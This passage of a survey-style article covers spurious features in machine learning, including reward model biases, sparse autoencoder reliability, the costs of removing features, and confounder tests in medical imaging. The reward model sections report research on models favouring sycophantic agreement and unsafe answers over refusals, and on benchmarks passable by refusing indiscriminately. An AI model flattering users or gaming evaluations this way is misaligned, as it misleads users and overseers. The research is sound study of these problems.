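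| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Across the datasets, the latents predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, while a reward model reached 0.766. Since guessing scores 0.5, the named features do not capture about a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. That third could come from shortcuts, sound judgements too subtle for 32 latents, or both.

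### Length, formatting and tone

A reviewer who sees that longer answers win still has to decide whether length is a shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as spurious in mathematical reasoning, which is sensible because length doesn't determine whether a proof is correct. The paper's reward model gave short and long solutions nearly the same average score, while the comparison models tended to give long ones lower scores. But length matters when a user asks for a brief summary, and an answer may be long because it contains more of what the user needs. Movva and colleagues treat controlling for length as optional.

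Whether formatting is a spurious feature also depends on the reward model's job. Bullet points have no bearing on whether a date is right, but they may help a reader follow instructions. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. Neither deleting the feature nor applying it to everyone would serve both the majority and this minority. When the researchers gave each annotator a separate weight for this one feature, they predicted that person's other choices slightly better. They suggest personalising style in this way but not political content, because personalising political content could create echo chambers.

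The sustainability result probably doesn't reflect hostility to environmentalism, since about 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found from the examples that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. But a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it. Removing the feature would prevent that, but would also stop the model from penalising digressions about sustainability. The model needs to learn when the topic is relevant, much as a text classifier has to learn how "not" combines with the rest of a sentence.

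Someone has to decide whether a reward model should learn LMArena voters' preference against refusals. The pattern would probably hold among new users of the site, so it is not spurious by the generalizability criterion. Movva and colleagues still reject it as harmful, because voters often chose unsafe answers over correct refusals. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Performance on the other questions did not change significantly.

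Overruling the voters is justified here because a vote records what one user wanted and leaves out the people the answer might harm. But a developer could use the same procedure to overrule people on a matter of taste. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) takes the opposite approach, sorting latents into positive and negative by their correlation with human preference. By that rule, a latent for complying with dangerous requests would count as positive on LMArena.

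The safety gain may also come partly from a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a program that searches text datasets for spurious features, reports that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predict the label in RewardBench 2's safety questions. A reward model that had learned to favour any refusal could do well on these questions without recognising which requests are dangerous. To rule this out, the developer would also have to test the reward model on harmless requests that a model should not refuse.

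### Correcting a reward model

Once a developer decides that formatting should not affect a reward model's scores, a program can find the latents that respond to it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type, then strip out the markup without changing the words. For each latent, they divided the average increase in activation due to the markup by a measure of how much the increase varied between pairs of answers, which favours latents that respond to formatting consistently. They set the ten highest-scoring latents to zero whenever the reward model was in use.

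Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six models on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer substance to style, and overall performance was preserved. Nobody had to interpret the ten latents, because the paired answers defined the unwanted feature. The same procedure could therefore suppress a feature that reviewers cannot name, if someone can produce pairs that differ only in that feature.

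*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) extends Ilyas and colleagues' idea of useful, non-robust features to text. It calls a latent unstable if the difference between its activations on two answers changes substantially, on average, when someone edits the answers without changing which one people should prefer. In one example, the reward model switches its preference between two answers about the Declaration of Independence when the better one gains a warning that it may be harmful or misleading and the worse one gains a statement that it is helpful and safe. Suppressing the latents most activated by such changes substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences.

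The definition of an unstable feature can also include sound features. A latent that detects warnings would be inactive on the original answers and active on the altered ones, so it would count as unstable because it detects warnings correctly. A reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning. Suppressing the latent would protect the reward model from fake warnings but could also stop it from responding to real ones.

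Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong, and finds a significant tendency to agree in all five reward models it tested. In the models' activations, the direction for agreement lies along the direction for reward, so projecting out one would also remove the other. Agreement is a good sign when the user is right but harmful when the user is mistaken, and deleting it would not teach a reward model to check which is the case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing answers with 64 corrective ones for each prompt, and found that reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for a significant share of the prompts that contained misconceptions.

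*BiasReducer* (2026) assigns particular latents to length, sycophancy and confidence while training the autoencoder, because sparsity alone does not determine which latent will represent which attribute. For length, it uses longer and shorter rewrites of answers to set the latent's direction. This assignment makes the latents easier to identify, but it covers only attributes someone has thought of. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias shifts optimisation pressure to other biases. A developer who suppresses formatting should therefore check whether the language model has started to write longer or more flattering answers.

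### Latents that come from the autoencoder

If a latent reflects something in the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should usually find it too. Delisle and Tan tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point and some details of the training order. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when each was set to zero. In GPT-2, an older language model, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

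The cause is massive activations, a few values so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Suppose an autoencoder has to reproduce 10 units along this direction. It could use one latent that points along it, or two latents tilted 45 degrees to either side, each with an activation of 7.07. The two latents contribute (5, 5) and (5, −5), which add up to (10, 0). A common training method called TopK limits how many latents can be active but not how large their activations are, so it does not favor the single latent, and each training run produces a different combination.

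Setting one of the tilted latents to zero leaves (5, −5). The main direction loses half its value, and an error of 5 appears in a direction that should be zero. In the four models that Delisle and Tan examined for this effect, errors outside the main direction could account for 88–100% of the damage. A reviewer studying such a latent would see that the model performs worse without it but would find no concept behind it. The latent would look like a useful but uninterpretable feature, although it is an artefact, in Buckner's sense, of how the autoencoder divides the signal.

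Penalising large activations solves most of the problem, because the two tilted latents need a total activation of 14.1, while the single latent needs 10. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, then adding it back to the reconstruction, also worked in the affected models. Delisle and Tan point out that SHIFT selects latents by the kind of ranking they found unreliable. But Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders with a penalty on large activations, so the original result was probably less vulnerable to this problem than a repetition with TopK would be.

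Many latents still fail to reproduce after the ranking is corrected. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder can function well without learning reproducible features. A high reconstruction score can also be misleading. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

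Latents can also be unreliable when an autoencoder is used on a model it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on a base language model to reward models derived from it. The autoencoders worked reasonably well in the first ten layers, but their reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude in later ones, so Sun and colleagues looked for formatting latents only in the early layers.

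A latent can also look more interpretable than it is. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent responded. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. These failures came from the latents rather than from poorly matched passages. People who did not know where the passages came from judged 79% of those that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

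Most readable latents passed this test, but the exceptions can mislead people debugging a model. A reviewer might remove a latent labelled "harmful requests" and believe that the model no longer uses that feature, when other latents still represent many such requests. Tian and colleagues found that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow. One known cause is that a general latent, such as "mathematics", can fail to activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" latent activates instead.

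### Chance findings and dense latents

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a link with some label will find links that arose by chance. If 32,000 latents had nothing to do with whether a film review is favourable, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about 1,600 of them. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. A classifier trained on both gives the latent a weight β and its knockoff a weight β̃, and the latent's score is

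W = |β| − |β̃|

If a latent has no real link with the label, its score W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar chose the lowest threshold t at which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) was at most 0.1. Of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, 129 passed. On average, at most a tenth of the latents selected this way should have no real link with the label.

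Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious goes too far, because a latent with a weak but real link can easily miss the threshold. The error rate is also approximate, since the knockoffs are generated as if activations followed a bell curve, and many latents are zero on most inputs. More importantly for a reviewer, the test detects only a link in the data, so the gender latents in the biographies would have passed easily. Controlling false discoveries can shorten the list of features to review, but the reviewer still has to separate core features from spurious ones.

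The test also gives a reason not to discard dense latents, which are active on a large share of inputs. They look suspicious because an autoencoder's latents are supposed to respond to something specific, but seven of Enkhbayar's ten highest-scoring latents were active on more than half of the inputs, and the top one on 74%. These latents carry information about sentiment, although the experiment does not show that the language model uses it.

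Some signals that look meaningless are vital to a model. Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that removing single weights that generate massive activations can severely degrade a language model. They also cite a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues (a different Sun) that published autoencoders for Gemma contain pairs of dense latents that point in opposite directions along the dominant axis. Activations in these autoencoders can't be negative, so recording a quantity that varies in both directions takes two latents. A reviewer who looked at only one of the pair could easily mistake it for noise.

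## What is lost when a valid feature is removed

When a reviewer mutes a latent that looked like noise, the model may become less accurate. The feature may have been valid, so the model has lost information it needed. Removing it may have damaged valid features that overlap with it inside the network. Or the model may now rely on another shortcut. The remedy is to restore the feature in the first case, remove it more precisely in the second, and deal with the other shortcut as well in the third. But the reviewer can't tell from the lower score which of these happened, and the score can fall even if the feature was spurious and none of them did.

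### The information the feature carried

The harm from removing a valid feature depends on what else the model can use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three independent signs of a disease each indicate the right diagnosis in 80% of patients. A model that follows the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Without one of the signs, the other two sometimes disagree and the model has to guess, so accuracy falls to 80%. Removing a second sign doesn't lower accuracy further, because a single sign is also right 80% of the time. A reviewer who tests features one at a time can therefore badly misjudge their value.

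In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) added four marks to photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of the pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on new pictures with the same pattern, although the animals alone allowed only about 73% accuracy. If the marks kept matching the label in deployment, they would be valid by the generalizability criterion, and removing them would lower accuracy by about 26 percentage points. But the network's accuracy was 0.0% on its worst group, so keeping the marks could lower accuracy far more if the pattern changed.

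### When the feature really was spurious

Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the target exactly and the removal leaves them intact. Researchers had previously attributed such drops to core features that are too noisy to replace the spurious one, or to the removal corrupting the core features. In Khani and Liang's mathematical setting, the spurious feature adds no information about the target beyond what the core features provide. But the model has more weights than training examples, so many rules fit the data, and the spurious feature affects which one the model learns.

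Suppose there are two core inputs, z₁ and z₂, and the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The only training example has core inputs (1, 0), a spurious input s of 1 and a label of 2. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in some settings. Without s, this fit gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, for a sum of 4. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, for a sum of 2.

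The two models differ at the core inputs (0, 1), where the true answer is 2:

| Value of s at (0, 1) | Prediction without s | Prediction with s | Effect of removing s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Error rises from 1 to 2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | Error falls from 3 to 2 |

The training example contains no information about z₂, so the model without s gives z₂ no weight. The model with s gives z₂ an indirect weight, because s depends on z₂. If s = z₁ + αz₂, that weight is α, and removing s does harm whenever α is between 0 and 4. The training example is the same for every α, so it can't show whether removing s would help.

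With more features, the effect of removing a spurious feature depends on whether that feature and the target are related in the same way in the directions that the training data covers and in those it misses. Groups of people can vary along different directions that the training data misses, so the same removal may help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang prove that removal can increase the error even when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature and the target are independent in both the training and the test data.

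They then trained a small neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person wore lipstick. One version also received a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Group | Share of test photographs | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
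| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |

Average accuracy fell slightly, but it rose 26 points for one group and fell 11 for another. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so this experiment measures the effect of removing an input, not all the information about earrings.

To classify comments as toxic or harmless, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms with a placeholder and trained a model on 500 labelled examples. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest accuracy gap between terms shrank from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 for toxic ones. But for comments that contained "gay", accuracy rose 19 points on harmless comments and fell 40 points on toxic ones. Some comments are toxic only because of the group they mention, so part of this loss came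 from removing valid information. Some labels were also biased, since annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

A cleaner test used pairs of handwritten digits. The model had to read the left digit, and the right digit matched it in 90% of the pairs. Hiding the label of the right digit lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, although that digit has no bearing on what the left one is. The difference shrank as the training set grew, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen. This kind of loss therefore matters most when labelled data are scarce.

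### Damage to features that share a direction

Projective ClArC and similar methods remove the part of the activations that lies along an unwanted feature's direction. A valid feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of ρ with the removed one keeps only 1 − ρ² of its squared length, as Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri point out in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026). That leaves 75% at a similarity of 0.5, 19% at 0.9, and nothing if the directions are exactly opposite. In 30 small networks that stored two features in opposite directions, removing one feature's direction raised the mean squared error for the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

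Correlated data can cause the same damage even when a network stores the features separately. Suppose one neuron encodes a bird's shape and another encodes the background. Both have a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.9 because most of the waterbirds are on water. Estimating the background direction by correlating each neuron with the background labels gives 0.9 for the shape neuron and 1 for the background neuron, so the direction is (0.9, 1). Its squared cosine similarity with the shape neuron is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45, so projecting it out removes about 45% of the shape feature's squared length. If shape and background were uncorrelated in the labelled images, the direction would be (0, 1), and removing it would leave the shape feature unchanged.

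A direction can even consist entirely of a valid feature. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained text classifiers that did not use a certain concept, then trained a detector for that concept on their activations. When the concept and the label were uncorrelated, the detector scored about 50%, as it should for an absent concept. Its score rose with the correlation, although the concept was still absent, because it was detecting the valid feature instead. Projecting out that direction would damage the valid feature without removing anything spurious.

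### Correction only under stated conditions

A feature can also be spurious for one class and valid for another. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognises horses by the hurdles they jump. Suppressing hurdles can also weaken the related feature for stripes, which the model needs to tell zebras from horses. The paper's method, reactive correction, therefore changes the activations only for images that meet a condition. The condition can be that the model predicts a class linked to the artefact (the paper's word for any unwanted pattern in the data), that a detector finds the artefact in the image, or both. An expert could also decide case by case.

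They first checked whether the unwanted directions contained anything else. In skin photographs, the direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. They then compared constant suppression with reactive correction, which applied only when both conditions were met. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and on images with an added reflection.

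| Network | Clean: original | Clean: always suppressed | Clean: reactive | Reflection: original | Reflection: always suppressed | Reflection: reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

Reactive correction avoided almost all the damage to performance on clean images, partly because it often has little effect. It also fixed much less of VGG16's problem with reflections than constant suppression did. Making a linked class the only condition for correction worked better for VGG16, which scored 78.2% on clean images and 47.7% on images with reflections.

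The method was more successful on computer-generated birds, where ResNet18 had learned to predict the wrong class from a green box. Suppressing the box constantly raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 100% but lowered it on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%. Suppressing it only when a detector found it gave 97.0% on pictures with the box and 97.6% on clean ones. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss an artefact and that an image with the artefact may still lose valid information. For example, suppressing a reflection in a patient's photograph may also suppress the pale patches, which are as important for that patient as for anyone else.

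### How separately networks store spurious features

A spurious feature can be removed without losing valid ones only if the network stores it separately from them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined this using skin photographs in which a coloured calibration patch appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they calculated the share of its heatmap's highlighted region that fell on the patch.

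In ResNet18, a convolutional network, the shares ranged from 0 to 0.8, with an average of 0.40. Some neurons consistently responded to the patch and others to the lesion, while many switched between the two from image to image. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average was 0.23 and no clear group of patch neurons emerged. The transformer still did not depend less on the patch, since its accuracy on its worst group was 16%, compared with 37% for ResNet18. Its heatmaps were more diffuse, which lowers the measured share, so the comparison between architectures is approximate.

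Switching off the ResNet18 neurons with shares above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%, and lowered it by at most 2 points in any other group. Le and colleagues then searched for a subnetwork using training data without the benign patch images, so that the search would discard connections that were useful only for recognising patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions was then similar, at about 45% with a patch and 49% without. But accuracy without a patch had been 57% before the search, so the discarded connections had also been useful for recognising cancer. A clinic using the corrected model would miss about eight more of every hundred cancers photographed without a patch.

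Last-layer retraining raised ResNet18's worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, while the average share on the patch hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. Retraining combines the neurons differently and does not need to separate the features, but the model keeps the information about the patch.

### Another shortcut takes over

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a developer corrects only one of two shortcuts. Their UrbanCars dataset contains city cars, such as sedans, and country vehicles, such as trucks. They pasted each vehicle onto an urban or rural background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the vehicle type in 95% of the training pictures.

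The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both did not match the car, compared with accuracy on pictures that had the same mix as the training data. Group DRO is a training method that minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
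| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO roughly doubled the loss from the other. Last-layer retraining showed the same pattern more weakly.

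The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet models associate a watermark with cardboard cartons, because many carton pictures in the training data carry one. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and by 36 points after training to reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference between these gains is three pictures.

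Li and colleagues interpret such results as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, but accuracy can fall even if the model relies on that shortcut no more than before. In Alavi's simplified linear model, a feature that agrees with the label in a fraction q of the training examples has a strength of log(q/(1 − q)). The model adds the strengths of features that point to the correct label, subtracts the strengths of those that point away from it, and is right if the result is positive. Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. If only the object points away from the correct label, the result is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Neutralising the background removes the 2 that helped offset the object, so the result is 3 − 4 = −1 and the model is wrong, although the object's strength is still 4.

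When both shortcuts mislead, neutralising the background improves the result from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as a developer neutralises more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups can fall. The UrbanCars results fit this, since every partial correction in the table reduced the loss when both shortcuts misled.

Removing one feature can also make a model rely more on a spurious one. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, a model gives two spurious inputs a weight of 2/3 each, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. When they removed hair colour from the lipstick model's inputs, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained on pictures with both a background shortcut and a watermark relied less on the background than one trained with the background shortcut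 alone. Removing the watermark might therefore make the model rely more on the background.

Alavi repeated the experiment with photographs of birds that had both a background shortcut and a watermark. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when Alavi neutralised the background, to 85.8% when he neutralised the watermark, and to 98.2% when he neutralised both. A partial correction can therefore be worthwhile, but the developer needs to check every combination of shortcuts to see where accuracy falls.

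### Remedies and their limits

Khani and Liang's remedy, robust self-training, tries to keep the benefit of a spurious feature without using the feature itself. The original model, which uses the spurious feature, predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled examples. A new model without that feature then learns from these predictions and the true labels. In the earlier example, the new model would learn the rule 2z₁ + αz₂, which gives the same predictions as the original model without using s. It would therefore keep the better prediction at (0, 1) if α is 1, but the worse one if α is −1.

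In the lipstick experiment, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy, reaching 83.2%, and kept accuracy at 58.7% for people wearing only earrings. It worked less well on the digits, where average accuracy returned to 92.7% but accuracy on mismatched pairs was only 56.7%, compared with 64.1% after plain removal. On toxic comments, self-training reached 89.6%. Khani and Liang explain that unlabelled data cannot restore information that was in the identity term itself.

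Other remedies make the projection more precise. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes SPLICE, which prevents any linear classifier from detecting the unwanted concept but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. This requires the concept and the label to have different directions. Samanta and colleagues show that preserving one direction exactly while removing another can amplify other activations, in the worst case by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the similarity between the two directions. At a similarity of 0.9, that factor is 2.3. If the developer then retrains the last layer without penalising large weights, SPLICE has no advantage over other projections that remove the same directions. If an unnoticed confounder contributes to the covariance with the label, SPLICE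 preserves that contribution too. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, instead confines each edit to the region that activations from natural inputs occupy, and reports that this better preserves other information.

To deal with several shortcuts at once, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which kind a new image resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both. The method requires the developer to know the shortcuts and be able to alter each one.

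Altering images can cause a model to lose a valid feature. Alavi simulated faulty edits by replacing some birds with birds of the other class while keeping the original labels. When 5% of the edits were faulty and only the background was neutralised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the model learned from the faulty images to disregard the bird. Checking a sample of 50 replacements was enough to expose them, since anyone can see that the bird has changed. A reviewer could not make the same check on an edited lung texture without knowing whether the texture is a sign of infection.

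## Tests that show what an unexplained feature is

A reviewer who cannot say whether a lung texture is a sign of infection can still test whether it predicts pneumonia at another hospital or among patients who share a scanner. The reviewer can also check whether the model's prediction changes when the texture changes, and whether the texture changes when the scanner does. None of these tests requires a name for the feature, and they can expose confounders that a comparison of models trained on the same data would miss.

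### A new hospital or a later date

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of network that many groups had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training X-rays of infected patients came from journal figures and websites, and those of other patients came from a single American hospital. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

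A drop like this shows that something the model learned does not carry over, but it may not be a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on faked speech, points out that ordinary changes in the data degrade almost any model. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost as much performance, and the gap remained when they counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. To judge a single feature, a reviewer should compare its correlation with the diagnosis at both sites, because the model's score also depends on every other feature.

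Good performance at a new site is reassuring only if the suspected confounder differs there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new hospitals, and that differences in how patients were positioned carried over. Some of the remaining performance may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) take this argument to an extreme case, in which one model detects the disease and another detects the patient's position. If the two features agree in every patient anyone can examine, the models make identical predictions, and testing at more hospitals cannot distinguish them. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them. Since no such patient is available, someone has to create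 the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. If the correlation also held throughout deployment, position would be a sound feature by the generalizability criterion, but a hospital could break the correlation just by changing its routine.

### Comparing similar patients

A reviewer who suspects a confounder can compare patients who do not differ in it. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with a network that detected hip fractures at Mount Sinai with an AUC of 0.78. The study paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that did not, choosing patients who were alike in more and more ways.

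| What the matched patients had in common | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The network would have passed a test that matched patients only on age and sex. When patients were matched on all the variables, it did no better than guessing, so its predictions had come mainly from the patient and hospital variables. It was a crude network, trained on small images with only 572 X-rays of fractures. A better network by Gale and colleagues in Australia scored 0.99 on both random and fully matched patients. However, the Australian data recorded fewer variables, so this result rules out fewer confounders.

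A sound feature can fail a matching test if the reviewer matches patients on a consequence of the disease. Suppose the lung texture shows how badly an infection has damaged the lung. Among patients with equally low blood oxygen, the texture might hardly predict pneumonia, because these patients differ much less in lung damage.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a related design that needs no new patients. It draws two more test sets from the original one: one where the confounder and the label are uncorrelated, and one where their correlation is the reverse of that in the training data. A model that ignores the confounder should score about the same on all three test sets.

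Matching can also help when a confounder resembles the disease. Glaucoma is more common in older people, so a model could use age as a shortcut, but ageing and glaucoma also both change the optic disc at the back of the eye. Either could explain why removing age from a model's activations makes it worse at detecting glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, pairs each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age, retrains the classifier on these pairs, and removes age and sex again. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis within the pairs, so the drop in performance should vanish if age was a shortcut and persist if the disease looks like ageing. Any removal does some damage, so Sharma also removes ages and sexes shuffled at random between patients and subtracts the average drop this causes.

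In one collection of retinal photographs, removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09, but this loss disappeared after matching on age. In four other cases, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex too. A reviewer who matched only on age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain every loss, but the test may be too insensitive to support that. When Sharma planted a genuine overlap in one model's activations, the loss on all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081, yet only 0.004 remained after matching and subtraction, which is below the 0.005 that Sharma gives as the smallest effect the test can resolve.

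### Changing the feature alone

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) says that a feature must be present in a model's activations to be a shortcut, but that its presence doesn't prove it is one. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept can appear important only because it correlates with another that the model uses. For example, income might appear important if it correlates with sex and the model relies on sex.

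The direct test is to change only the feature and see whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right side markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. A marker typical of infected patients raised the predicted odds of infection. Pasting anything into an image could change the prediction, so they also swapped random patches of the same size. Those swaps changed the output significantly less.

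*HullProbe* (2026) checks a test of this kind against known answers. The researchers trained ship classifiers on images in which the hull's appearance usually matched the label, although the true cue was the superstructure above it. They weakened the shortcut to different degrees and then recoloured the hulls. The share of correct predictions that flipped correlated at −0.97 with worst-group accuracy across 35 combinations of method and shortcut. This share was correctly near zero for a watermark too small for the model to learn.

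If editing the feature changes the prediction, the model relies on that feature. But a model should also respond to a valid sign of disease, so this result supports removing the feature only when the reviewer has another reason to think it spurious. If the prediction doesn't change, removing the feature will probably have little effect, unless the edit missed it or another feature carries the same information.

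A reviewer can't manually add a texture they can't see to an X-ray, but they can switch off the corresponding latent, if there is one, or use an image generator. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) argues that changing one suspect variable in generated images can expose a shortcut even when every available test set shares the training data's bias. This requires strong assumptions about what causes what. For example, illness can affect which view staff take, so an edit that adds fluid around the lung could either keep the angle of the X-ray the same or change it too, and these two edits answer different questions.

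### Changing the suspected cause

A reviewer who suspects that a feature reflects the scanner can scan the same tissue on another scanner and check whether the feature changes. *SCORPION* (2025) scanned the same tissue on five scanners. Comparing each image with a reference scanner's image of the same tissue revealed differences that were hard to see when all the images were plotted together, because the scanners overlapped so much. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses the same design, with 323 specimens each scanned on six scanners, to measure how much the prediction of a cancer mutation varies with the scanner.

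The tissue is the same in every scan, so a consistent difference in the feature must come from the scanning. The feature may still be useful, because a real sign of disease can look sharper on a better scanner. The reviewer should compare how much the feature shifts between scanners with how much it differs between sick and healthy tissue. A feature that does not shift does not depend on the scanner, but it could still depend on how a laboratory stained the tissue or which patients it came from.

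The same approach could test whether DNA fragment length is a sign of Alzheimer's disease. A laboratory could split each blood sample, process one half immediately, and store the other for as long as the slowest clinic does before processing it. If storage alone changed the lengths by as much as the disease appears to, the original result would be in doubt.

### Predicting the target without the evidence

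A reviewer can also train a second model only on information that should not be enough to predict the label, such as the date, the scanner or the background of a photograph. If the second model does well, the data contain a shortcut.

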